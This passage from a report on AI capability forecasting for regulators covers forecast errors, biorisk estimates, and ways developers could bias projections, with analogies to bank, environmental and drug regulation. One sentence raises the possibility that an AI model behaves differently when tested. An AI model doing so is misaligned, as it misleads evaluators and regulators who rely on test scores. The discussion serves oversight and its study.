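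Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

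Some forecasts can't be fully scored because the test used to check them is too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could measure Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon only as "at least" 16 hours, because METR's tasks weren't hard enough to find the limit. A forecast of 10 hours would clearly be too low, but nobody can tell from this result whether a forecast of 30 hours would be right.

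### The capability index and the release that beat its trend

A capability index that combines several tests partly avoids this problem, because it stays useful for longer than any one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method doesn't assume any pattern of growth over time, so if the scores rise in a straight line, that trend is not built in.

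Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of AI model. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it extended this trend line and gave a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model. For 9 November, the line gives a score of about 168, with an interval of about 164 to 174.

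Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 that day, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gave it a score of 174. That was about six points above the forecast's central line, or five months ahead of schedule at the usual pace, and at the top of the interval. The forecast was respectable in terms of coverage, but its reliability for a safety claim depends on which figure someone used. The central line stays just below 170 until the end of 2026, so a developer who relied on it to promise that no AI model would reach 170 this year would have been wrong by November. The top of the interval for the end of December is about 176, so a developer who used that figure would have had reason not to make the promise.

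Epoch AI's interval accounts for uncertainty in the scores and the slope, and for the usual scatter of AI models around the line. But all 500 refits behind it are straight lines, so it leaves out the chance that the trend will bend. A bend can matter more than all the other sources of uncertainty combined. Extending the older 6-point trend to November 2026 would have given a projected score of about 146, roughly 28 points too low.

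The newer line may also have the wrong shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found strong evidence in three that progress had sped up since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted those three measures best. But for any single measure, several accelerating curves also fitted well, and they would give higher forecasts.

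In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought that one earlier Anthropic release beating the trend should barely change the best estimate. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made an unusually large increase in computation that it couldn't repeat. In either case, the next model would fall back towards the trend. If AI was instead speeding up Anthropic's research, the next model would be further above it.

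METR's later study at Anthropic favours the last explanation, and it surprised some careful forecasters. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR estimated roughly two times. Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

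### Biological risk

In biology, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI models would improve and overestimated how much the models would help people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

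In the survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match a team of virologists on a virology test until after 2030. The researchers then had people take the test to set the human baseline, and found that AI models had already passed that baseline. Results from the test's developers suggest that the first model to do so was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. It scored 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. If o3 was the first model to match the team, the median forecast was more than five years too late.

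That error also affected the estimates of harm. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, including this one. A regulator who accepted the forecast date would have kept using 0.3% until after 2030, although by the specialists' own reasoning the risk had already risen fivefold. The specialists thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would reduce it to 0.4%.

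The opposite mistake came to light in a randomised trial of laboratory skills. Participants attempted three core tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives the median forecasts and the results:

| Group | Forecast success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
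| Internet only | 12% | 7% |
| With AI models | 27% | 5% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the group with AI did no better than the group without it. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. An AI model can evidently answer a virologist's questions well without enabling a less skilled person to do the work, and a risk model has to estimate that step from capability to harm. One trial is limited evidence, however, and AI models have improved a great deal since the mid-2025 models it used.

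### Estimates of training computation

A projection can be wrong because of its inputs as well as its structure. Most leading companies keep secret how much computation they use to train their AI models, so outsiders estimate it. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

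The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). One participant pointed out that the word "most" leaves open whether the largest AI models used more. The disclosure also covers only one company, and Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

Overestimating the computation used can make a projection too reassuring, even though the error may seem cautious. Suppose an analyst thinks a company needed 4 × 10^26 operations to reach a dangerous level of hacking ability, but it needed only 8 × 10^25. The analyst will conclude that anyone limited to 10^26 operations is safely below that level, when they could already reach it. The analyst will also give too much credit to computation and too little to better algorithms, and so may expect progress to slow when spending does.

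Regulators have relied on such estimates in setting thresholds. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable AI models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish also wanted rules to be based partly on what an AI model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A wrong estimate of training compute is easier to correct than a wrong growth rate, because the developer knows the true figure and a regulator could demand it.

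### Why harm probabilities can seldom be scored

Nobody can score the specialists' 0.3% the way Todd scored his 32%. The chance of ten years passing without an epidemic of the kind they described is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.13. It would take about 250 years without one to favour it by a factor of 20, and the risk would not stay constant nearly that long.

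Many harm forecasts are also conditional. If governments and companies adopt the safeguards, nobody will observe how many epidemics would have occurred without them, so the 1.5% estimate cannot be checked. If an epidemic does occur, investigators may not be able to tell whether AI made the difference.

Forecasters can at least show how unsure they are. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the author and eleven reviewers gave low, middle and high estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Readers can see where the contributors disagree and compare the ranges with those from other studies. But giving a wide range doesn't make a forecast well calibrated, and this weakness is more extreme in extinction forecasts.

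The practical alternative is to score forecasts of the steps that lead to harm. The laboratory trial did this for one step, and after seeing its results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A regulator could ask for more forecasts of this kind, such as how many novices will complete a safe version of a task by a given date. Errors in these forecasts would show which parts of a risk model deserve less trust, though the final probability of harm would remain unscored.

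### The direction of the errors

Forecasts of what AI models can do have mostly been too low since early 2025. This holds for mathematics, programming, hacking, virology and time horizons, and for forecasters from the public to AI researchers. Forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have been too low for revenue, too high in the laboratory trial and about right for the wider economy.

A bias towards low forecasts particularly weakens a claim that an AI model will stay below a threshold. The developer's forecast of 46% is 0.15 below the 50% threshold in log-odds. Suppose the past errors of its method follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure). If the errors average zero, the AI model has a 36% chance of crossing the threshold within the year. If outcomes have averaged 0.3 above the forecasts, the chance is 65%.

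| Average past error | Chance that the AI model crosses 50% | Highest score today that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 20% |
| Forecasts 0.3 too low | 65% | 16% |

Adding 0.3 to every new forecast to correct the bias assumes that the bias will last. Many of the misses occurred because progress sped up and forecasters expected it to slow down again. Ten misses with this shared cause are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than ten unrelated ones. Forecasters who learn from these misses may also overshoot next time.

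A regulator could still apply the correction to reassuring forecasts until there is evidence that a method no longer errs low, since a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. The same record makes alarming forecasts of capability more credible. If a method has usually been too low and now projects a score of 59%, the true score is more likely to be above 59% than below it.

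## How projections can be manipulated, and what prevents it

A developer that wants to release an AI model can gain from a low forecast, whereas most of the forecasters who underestimated AI progress had little to gain from one. The developer usually supplies the data and chooses the forecasting method. It can lower the forecast without falsifying any scores, because several choices in a projection have more than one defensible answer.

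### Twenty-four forecasts from one set of tests

Suppose that the hypothetical AI model, which now scores 30% against a threshold of 50%, scored 10% two years ago, 15% a year ago and 20% six months ago with older tools. To forecast next year's score, the developer adds the average yearly rise over some period to today's score. It can measure the rise over two years, one year or six months, using raw scores or log-odds. It can also use the full task suite or one of three smaller sets that leave out some tasks, such as those whose answers have appeared online. Three periods, two scales and four task sets give 24 possible analyses. For simplicity, suppose that each smaller set shifts every forecast by a fixed number of points.

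| Task set | Raw scores, 2 years | Raw scores, 1 year | Raw scores, 6 months | Log-odds, 2 years | Log-odds, 1 year | Log-odds, 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 40% | 45% | 50% | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Without the longest tasks | 43% | 48% | 53% | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| Without tasks whose answers are online | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% | 48% | 53% |
| Without the easiest tasks | 35% | 40% | 45% | 41% | 46% | 51% |

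Sixteen of the forecasts stay below the threshold and eight reach it. A developer could report only the 35% forecast and give an honest reason for each choice: two years is the longest record, a straight line is the simplest curve, and the easiest tasks reveal little about dangerous abilities. A campaign group that wanted to stop the release could defend the 59% forecast about as well.

The developer also decides how to treat outliers, where to set the threshold and which test run to report. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was treated, though METR published every version. If the developer in the example raised its threshold to 60%, all 24 forecasts would stay below it. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the lowest of five runs will be about 3.5 points below the mean on average. With two options for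 each of these three choices, the 24 analyses would become 192.

A forecast is weaker evidence if the developer picked it from several. In the earlier Bayesian example, a prediction of "below" raised a reviewer's confidence from 60% to 82%, although the method also predicted "below" for 30% of the AI models that crossed the threshold. Suppose the developer tries five such methods, whose errors are independent, and reports one that predicts "below". If the AI model is going to cross the threshold, the chance that at least one method predicts "below" is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If it is going to stay below, the chance is almost 100%. The reviewer's confidence should rise only to 64%, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the other four methods will still raise it to 82%.

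The 24 analyses use overlapping data, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent attempts. But in this example, five attempts were enough to remove most of the forecast's value.

A developer can get very different forecasts by fitting the same formula to the same data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined a standard scaling law that uses five adjustable numbers to relate an AI model's error to its size and the amount of training data. The usual software tries many starting values for these numbers and returns the best match it finds. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training results, looked for other values that matched the data at least as well, and extended each resulting curve to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data. The curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given error differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on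 the dataset.

Part of that disagreement arose because the software had not found the best possible match. But on an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best match still differed by a factor of about 75. A developer could therefore change a long-range forecast by changing the software's starting values, a detail that few reviewers would think to ask about. The developer could also change the forecast by choosing a different formula. According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), researchers may base that choice on intuition, earlier work or the data they happen to have.

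The choice of test data can make a method look better than it is. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Depending on which four datasets they selected, about as many as most studies use, someone could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. The paper counts accidental selection as cherry-picking too, and a developer could mislead a regulator this way without meaning to.

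*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a deliberately silly example from a related field, in which programs sort sequences of measurements into classes. The supposed improvement to a standard method was to discard the first quarter of every sequence. Tests on the whole archive confirmed that this is a bad idea, but it looked excellent on the 20 datasets selected for reporting.

### Banks' own risk models

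Bank regulators have let companies calculate their own risk, and economists have measured the results. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Since 2007, international rules known as Basel II have let large banks use their own risk models to estimate the chance that each borrower will default within a year. Regulators put that estimate into a formula, and a lower estimate means the bank needs less capital. Holding capital is costly, so banks have a reason to make their estimates low.

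German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so two banks could lend to the same company in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, although the estimate affected only one bank's capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares these estimates and finds that those that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that didn't. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

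The default estimates used to set capital were also lower than actual default rates. If regulators had used the actual rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more. The banks charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. Banks didn't significantly lower their estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. But the underestimates were worse for loans issued in the year after the reform than for those issued in the year before. Banks with less capital to spare, which had more to gain, also gave lower estimates for the same company than other banks did.

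*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in the United States. For large loans that several banks had made jointly, it compared each bank's estimate of the chance of default with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. Among the 15 banks, one bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital was as large as one percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

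Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time. It therefore probably doesn't arise just because some banks are more comfortable with risk, and so hold less capital and worry less about borrowers. The estimates from banks with low capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, so the banks had probably left out some of what they knew.

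An understatement of 22–29% could easily change a decision about an AI model. If the true chance of crossing a threshold is 1.25%, understating it this much would give a reported figure between 0.89% and 0.98%, just under the 1% cut-off in the earlier example. AI developers may also find it easier than banks to understate a risk. A bank's estimates can be compared with the defaults that occur each year, and often with other banks' assessments of the same company, whereas an AI developer may be the only one with full access to its unreleased model. On the other hand, a reviewer is much more likely to spot a convenient choice in a single trend line than in the more than 100 risk models, with thousands of parameters, that many banks have.

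### Treating projections as answers

Regulators make manipulation easier when they expect a projection to settle a question. Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010), in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, argue that American policymakers too often treat computer models as "answer machines" that produce decisive facts. A lot can depend on those answers. For example, a US state can lose federal highway money if it can't use models to show that its air will meet national standards by a deadline.

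Each projection depends on a series of judgements. Someone modelling the water quality of a river has to decide which factors matter most, such as oxygen, flow or depth. They must then choose where and how often to measure oxygen, and which equation to use to connect the measurements. A policymaker who sees only the final figure won't know how much other choices might have changed it.

Wagner and colleagues argue that people in regulatory disputes exploit this misunderstanding. An AI developer could do so by presenting a forecast of 46% as a finding without mentioning the two-year window behind it. Its opponents could present the window as improper, although every trend line needs one. Wagner and colleagues warn that some policymakers may reject models outright once they learn that the results aren't decisive. They think this would be a mistake, because most environmental regulation would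 stop without models. They would prefer policymakers to use models to understand how a system works and where the important uncertainties are.

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI forecasts with slanted forecasts in local politics. When the council in the author's city considers a new railway, politicians who support it produce an optimistic forecast and their opponents produce a pessimistic one, by adjusting assumptions such as how many drivers will switch to trains and how many jobs will appear near the stations. The author sees similar weaknesses in the projection models behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but does not suspect bad faith, and advises non-experts to be very sceptical of any predictive model that lacks academic consensus.

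One commenter asked what neutral standard the author was using for "evidence". Medical researchers learn from animals even though animals are imperfect stand-ins for patients. In the commenter's view, scaling laws, benchmarks and METR's measurements are also evidence, even if they aren't strong or definitive. The commenter added that keeping the status quo is also a decision, which people have to make with whatever evidence they have.

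In the railway example, politicians on each side would have produced a favourable forecast whatever the real prospects for traffic. The commenter is right that imperfect evidence is still evidence, but that doesn't address this problem. A better test than academic consensus is whether the forecaster would have reported an unwelcome result. Requiring consensus would also exclude honest forecasts made with new methods, and nearly all methods for forecasting AI are new. The council at least hears from both sides and can compare their assumptions, while an AI regulator may receive only the developer's forecast.

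### Manipulating the inputs

If a regulator counted only inputs as evidence, the developer would have to defend its window and curve as part of the argument. That would expose many of the choices behind the 24 forecasts. But the banks' experience suggests that developers could then manipulate the inputs instead. Regulators had fixed the formula for capital requirements, and the banks' bias was in the estimates of default that went into it.

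An AI developer could bias a forecast by putting less effort into the tests that supply its data. Suppose weak elicitation produces a score of 25% today instead of 30%, while last year's score remains 15%. The rise over the year then looks smaller, and the log-odds forecast for next year falls from 51% to 39%. If testers also retest last year's tools with enough effort to raise the old score to 18%, the forecast falls to 34%. Every score would come from a real test, so a reviewer could detect the problem only by comparing how much effort went into each test, or by repeating the tests with better methods.

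Developers can also choose benchmarks on which progress has been slow. The Forum post raises the opposite concern, that companies train AI models on tasks similar to a benchmark's and get scores that overstate the models' general ability. A developer may want high scores on the tests that customers see and low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, so reviewers could compare the two. If an AI model leads public programming rankings but does badly on hacking puzzles, the developer should have to explain why.

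An AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested, in which case its scores could mislead even an honest developer.

### Choosing the method before seeing the result

A regulator could require the developer to register its method before testing the AI model, including the time window, curve, task set, treatment of outliers, threshold and number of runs. The developer would then have to report the one forecast of the 24 that used this method, or explain why it had changed the method. *The UCR Time Series Archive* points out that outsiders otherwise have almost no way to know whether researchers selected their data before or after seeing the results. The developer can file its plan confidentially, so secrecy is not much of an obstacle.

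But the developer already knows its old scores when it registers a forecasting method, so it could calculate which method gives the lowest forecast and register that one. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the developer to keep the same method for several AI models, since a method that lowers the forecast for one model might raise it for the next. The regulator would still have to allow changes for good reasons, as when METR added longer tasks to its suite.

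### Reporting every reasonable analysis

The developer could instead report all 24 forecasts, so that the regulator would see the range from 35% to 59% and learn which choices mattered most. For example, with the full suite and log-odds, changing the window moves the forecast from 46% to 56%. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend something similar for scaling laws. Their algorithm finds the range of predictions from all the curves that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, so nobody can pick a convenient curve from among them.

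Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. A developer could add 24 more reassuring variants, which would reduce the share of forecasts that reach the threshold from a third to a sixth. The highest forecast would still be 59%, so the regulator should pay more attention to the range than to the share. But an opponent could widen the range by adding an extreme curve, so the regulator would do better to choose the analyses itself, or at least agree on them before the tests. Even a complete set of analyses won't reveal an error they all share, such as weak elicitation. Mlodozeniec and Frei's range has a similar limit because it covers only one formula.

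### Releasing data and code

Outsiders who have the data and code can find mistakes and try the choices that the developer rejected. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed the data behind a well-known scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. The published curve did not fit the reconstructed data well, and the paper's own curve was closer for 90% of the observations. Rounding in the published figures did not fully explain the difference. If the reconstruction is right, a company that used the original law to plan a much larger AI model could have divided its computation badly between model size and training data.

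Such corrections can come too late. *When All Models Are Wrong*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff identified public debt above 90% of national income as unsafe. Other researchers later traced this finding to a coding error, but the finding had already shaped the debate over government spending cuts.

The article proposes a "sensitivity audit" whenever someone wants to use a model for policy. Auditors would ask who owns the model and who benefits from it, look for hidden assumptions, and check whether anyone had exaggerated or understated the uncertainty to get a preferred result. They would also need a model simple enough to examine. One model for assessing the safety of nuclear waste disposal had 286 interacting parts, so many that critics thought even experts could not understand it.

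US government guidelines already require agencies to make the models behind regulatory decisions available to third parties, who can test how the conclusions change with different inputs. Issues in Science and Technology acknowledges that opponents could use such audits to obstruct regulation. In AI, releasing everything would also be dangerous, because a public suite of hacking or biology tasks could help attackers, and developers could train on it. Outsiders also can't tell from released code how many analyses the developer ran and discarded unless it also releases its complete logs.

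Commercial secrecy prevents the public release of much of the rest. METR, for example, could not publish some of the evidence behind its assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI. A regulator can often demand such material and read it in private, but it can't easily ask the wider research community to check it. *Chinchilla Scaling* depended on outsiders being able to work with the data.

### Reruns by the regulator

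A regulator could repeat the tests and calculations. If the developer had reported the lowest of five runs, a few more runs would probably reveal it. A regulator with its own skilled testers could also detect weak elicitation. But a rerun with the developer's tasks, tools and curve would reproduce any bias in those choices.

Checks by the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, show that thorough reviews of banks' internal models can find serious problems but take a lot of work. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks over about five years. Inspectors found more than 5,800 problems, about 30% of them severe. Correcting these problems increased the banks' risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need, by 12%, or about €275 billion. This figure doesn't measure manipulation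 alone, because some problems arose where rules were unclear or countries had interpreted them differently.

German supervisors had also examined and approved each bank's risk models before the bank could use them to set capital, and Behn and colleagues still found the bias. An AI regulator would have to work faster than the ECB, since companies release new AI models every few months. It would also need clear standards. The ECB was more likely to order a change when the rules were specific, and often asked only for better documentation and justification when they left banks free to design their own methods. The EU Code leaves AI companies free to choose their projection methods, so its regulator may often only be able to ask for a better explanation.

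### Independent backtests and second opinions

A backtest by someone other than the developer can reveal a bias even if nobody has thought to look for its cause. The tester should choose the cases and use plenty of them. Roque and colleagues found that the risk of wrongly naming a method as the best was about 40% lower when testing on six datasets instead of three.

But a backtest is useful only if somebody acts on the result. Banks had to check their approved risk models every year and correct those that didn't match actual defaults, yet the underestimates persisted in every year up to 2012, when the German data end. Plosser and Santos noted that the rules set no specific penalty for a risk model that performed badly. An AI regulator could discourage developers from forecasting too low by requiring a larger safety margin after each forecast that did.

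Backtests are also slow, and even banks struggled with rare events. In 96% of its investigations of loan portfolios with few defaults, the ECB found at least one severe problem with the estimates of default or loss, partly because the banks had few cases to learn from. Secrecy makes backtesting harder in AI, because outsiders can't score a developer's private forecasts or include AI models they don't know about.

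An AI regulator could get a quicker check by paying an outside group to forecast the same test score and asking the developer to explain any large difference. The group would need access to the AI model and its past results to do this well. Behn and colleagues found less bias in banks' estimates for the few German companies that had outside credit ratings, probably because a regulator could compare the estimate with the rating. Plosser and Santos likewise found that a bank's capital had less influence on its estimates for publicly traded companies, which have more information available about them.

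Comparisons can also encourage companies to copy one another. Plosser and Santos warn that banks might report the estimate they expect other banks to report, and AI companies that pool their forecasts under the EU Code could do the same. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting every company's forecast before sharing any of them.

### Simpler limits

In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) see advantages in simpler rules that give banks less to manipulate. One example is a leverage ratio, which ties a bank's capital to its total lending and other assets instead of its own estimates of risk. An AI regulator could ignore developers' forecasts and set one limit for all of them, such as a score of 23% when the threshold is 50%. Developers could not then gain by choosing a convenient curve, but they could still gain by testing weakly. The regulator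 would also need its own forecast to choose that limit.

Companies can exploit simple rules too. Before Basel II, regulators sorted loans into a few broad risk groups, and banks had an incentive to pick the riskiest loans in each group because those paid more interest and required no extra capital. A single limit on test scores would have a similar weakness if it applied equally to an AI model that its developer monitors closely and one whose weights anyone can download.

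## How other regulators treat model outputs

Bank regulators let lenders use their own risk models to set capital requirements, and the lenders' estimates turned out too low. Regulators of pollution, medicines, nuclear power and automated vehicles also rely on projections, because they have to act before anyone can observe the harm. These regulators differ in how much checking they require and how much weight they give model outputs.

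### Pollution models in American courts

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses models to project, for example, how far a factory's fumes will spread or how much electricity a state will use several years from now. Companies and states often challenge the resulting rules in court. In *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, McGarity and Wagner (2003) reviewed 30 years of these cases and found that judges usually accept the EPA's projections if it explains them properly.

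An agency can rely on a computer model if it discloses the data and assumptions, considers public comments, and makes the final decision itself. When experts disagree about the science, judges normally defer to the agency. Under the usual legal test, they overturn a decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence.

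In *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), small refineries challenged a limit on the lead in their petrol. The EPA had used an economic model from the Department of Energy to check that they could meet the limit. The model averaged all small refineries together, even though some had no equipment for raising octane without lead. The EPA replied that these refineries could buy the components they needed or lead credits, and it documented a working market for both. The court upheld the projection, reasoning that all models simplify the world and that it could reverse the EPA only if the simplification made the agency's conclusions unreasonable.

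In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the court sent back part of an EPA decision limiting power plants' emissions because the agency couldn't explain why it trusted a model's result. To set the limits, the EPA had to project how fast electricity use would grow. The court agreed that it could use a general model for this, but the model predicted a fall in use that the available evidence directly contradicted. The EPA kept its growth figures and explained them more fully, and the same court accepted them in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2004).

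Judges in such cases examine the agency's reasons and mostly do not assess whether its forecast is accurate. Suppose the AI model's score had doubled to 30% over the past year, but its developer forecast a score of 28% a year from now. A reviewer who followed *Appalachian Power* would demand an explanation. The forecasts of 46% and 59% would probably both pass, because the forecasters could give sensible reasons for either rate of improvement.

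Judges defer to the EPA because Congress gave it the job of making these decisions. An AI developer submitting a safety case also couldn't claim that deference, because it has no such authority and has a stake in the result. The case law is more useful to an AI regulator that wants to require safeguards based on its own forecast and may have to defend that forecast in court.

Judges defer much less when a challenger shows that a general model fails in a particular case, such as one outside what modellers call its "application niche" (the conditions it is meant to cover). In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the EPA had applied a general model of how air pollutants spread to an industrial chemical called MDI. Manufacturers showed that MDI is a solid at 20°C and so wouldn't escape as a gas, and the court found no rational relationship between the model and the chemical. A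 scaling law fitted to knowledge tests would be open to the same objection if a developer used it to forecast hacking ability.

In *Ohio v. EPA*, a case from the 1980s, the EPA had let two power plants on the shore of Lake Erie increase their emissions by 400%, relying on a reassuring projection from a standard air model that nobody had tested at the site. The court called this arbitrary but said it wasn't requiring every model to be tested at every site. McGarity and Wagner think the decision was probably exceptional. In 2024, the Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan to reduce smog across 23 states. Other courts had already blocked part of the plan's legal basis in about half of those states, and the EPA had probably failed to explain whether its calculations still held for the rest.

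Pessimistic assumptions need some factual support too, but not much. One EPA test simulated what would leak from waste in a badly run municipal landfill. When the EPA applied it to mining waste, a court asked for evidence that mining waste ever went to such landfills. The EPA later produced limited and inconclusive eyewitness reports, and the court accepted them. The court rejected the same assumption for waste from old gasworks, because the EPA had no evidence that anyone sent it to landfills. By this standard, someone who wanted an AI regulator to plan for very fast improvement would need at least one example of it, and GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on a hacking test would probably be enough.

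The amount of support a projection needs also depends on the law behind the decision. Most environmental statutes require agencies to err on the side of public health, or strongly suggest that they should. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, however, must by law weigh costs against benefits, and a court overturned its ban on a type of foam insulation that gave off formaldehyde. The commission's risk model had estimated that living with the foam for nine years added between 0 and 51 in a million to a person's cancer risk. The court said that precise estimates require precise data. Critics attacked the ruling, but it shows that a legislature can decide in advance which side loses when a projection is uncertain.

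Regulators can sometimes act without a projection. According to the National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), few sophisticated environmental models existed when Congress wrote the main pollution laws in the 1970s. Congress therefore relied heavily on technology standards, which required factories to match the pollution controls of the better plants in their industry. Regulators could set these standards without predicting their effect on a river. This crude method allowed regulation to begin, though the EPA still needed models to find out whether the controls were sufficient.

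Congress returned to this approach in 1990 for hazardous air pollutants. The EPA had tried to regulate them by risk and had made little progress, largely because it lacked good data and models linking emissions to disease. Under the new law, the EPA first required the best controls that industry had achieved and assessed the remaining risk afterwards. It issued more than 100 of these standards between 1993 and the National Research Council's report. An AI regulator could likewise begin by requiring every developer to match the strongest safeguards in the industry, and use forecasts only to decide whether to require more. However, even the strongest existing safeguards might be inadequate.

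### Medicines and medical devices

Drug companies use models to predict, for example, what dose will suit patients they haven't tested. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) gives common rules for judging these predictions. The ICH is an international council of drug regulators and industry bodies. Its regulatory members adopted M15 on 29 January 2026, and the guideline took effect in the European Union on 23 July. The US Food and Drug Administration announced its final version, *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), on 3 June. The American version is not binding, so companies may use another approach that satisfies the law.

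M15 comes close to settling, for medicines, what to call a projection. Its term for the results of a model is "model outcomes". They become evidence only once an assessment has found them appropriate for helping to answer a stated question. The assessment works roughly as follows:

1. The company states the question, such as which dose to give children aged six to eleven.
2. It describes the context of use, meaning what the model will do, which data went into it and what other evidence bears on the question.
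3. It rates the model's influence on the decision as low, medium or high. If the model is the only support, its influence is high.
4. It rates the consequence of a wrong decision in the same way, taking account of how severe the harm could be and how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.
5. It combines the two ratings into a "model risk".
6. It sets technical criteria strict enough for that risk, then checks the code, the model's performance and whether the model suits this particular use.
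7. A team drawn from several disciplines decides whether the results count as evidence.

If influence and consequence are both low or both high, the model risk has the same rating. If they differ, the higher rating may determine the model risk. The table gives invented examples.

| Projection | Influence | Consequence of error | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A children's dose that a trial in children will also test, for a drug with mild side effects | Low | Low | Low |
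| The same dose with no trial in children, for a drug that can damage the heart | High | High | High |
| A trend line that is the only support for releasing an AI model for a year | High | High | High |
| The same trend line, with monthly tests and the power to withdraw the AI model | Medium | Medium or high | Medium or high |

Monthly tests reduce the trend line's influence because the regulator no longer relies on it alone. The power to withdraw the AI model reduces the likely harm from a mistake. But if that harm is still high, M15's method could require the strictest checks even though the trend line has less influence. That seems right for an AI model that could help cause a catastrophe within a month.

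For a high-risk use, those checks may include validation against independent data. M15 encourages this validation and describes it as essential in some cases. The guideline also recommends that companies write an analysis plan before they open the data or run the analysis. They should justify any data they exclude, consider alternatives to their main assumptions and explain any departure from the plan. Regulators should be able to examine the data and code. Under these rules, a developer choosing among 24 possible forecasts of an AI model's score would find it much harder to hide its choices.

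M15 has gaps that would matter more for AI. It sets no required level of accuracy, and instead tells companies to meet the accepted standards for their method and to agree technical criteria with the regulator. AI forecasting has no accepted standards yet. The team in the last step also belongs to the company, and the guideline notes that "assessment" doesn't mean regulatory review. A company can therefore label its own output as evidence before the regulator has looked at it. The regulator can still reject the output, so the label is harmless as long as reviewers don't treat it as a final decision.

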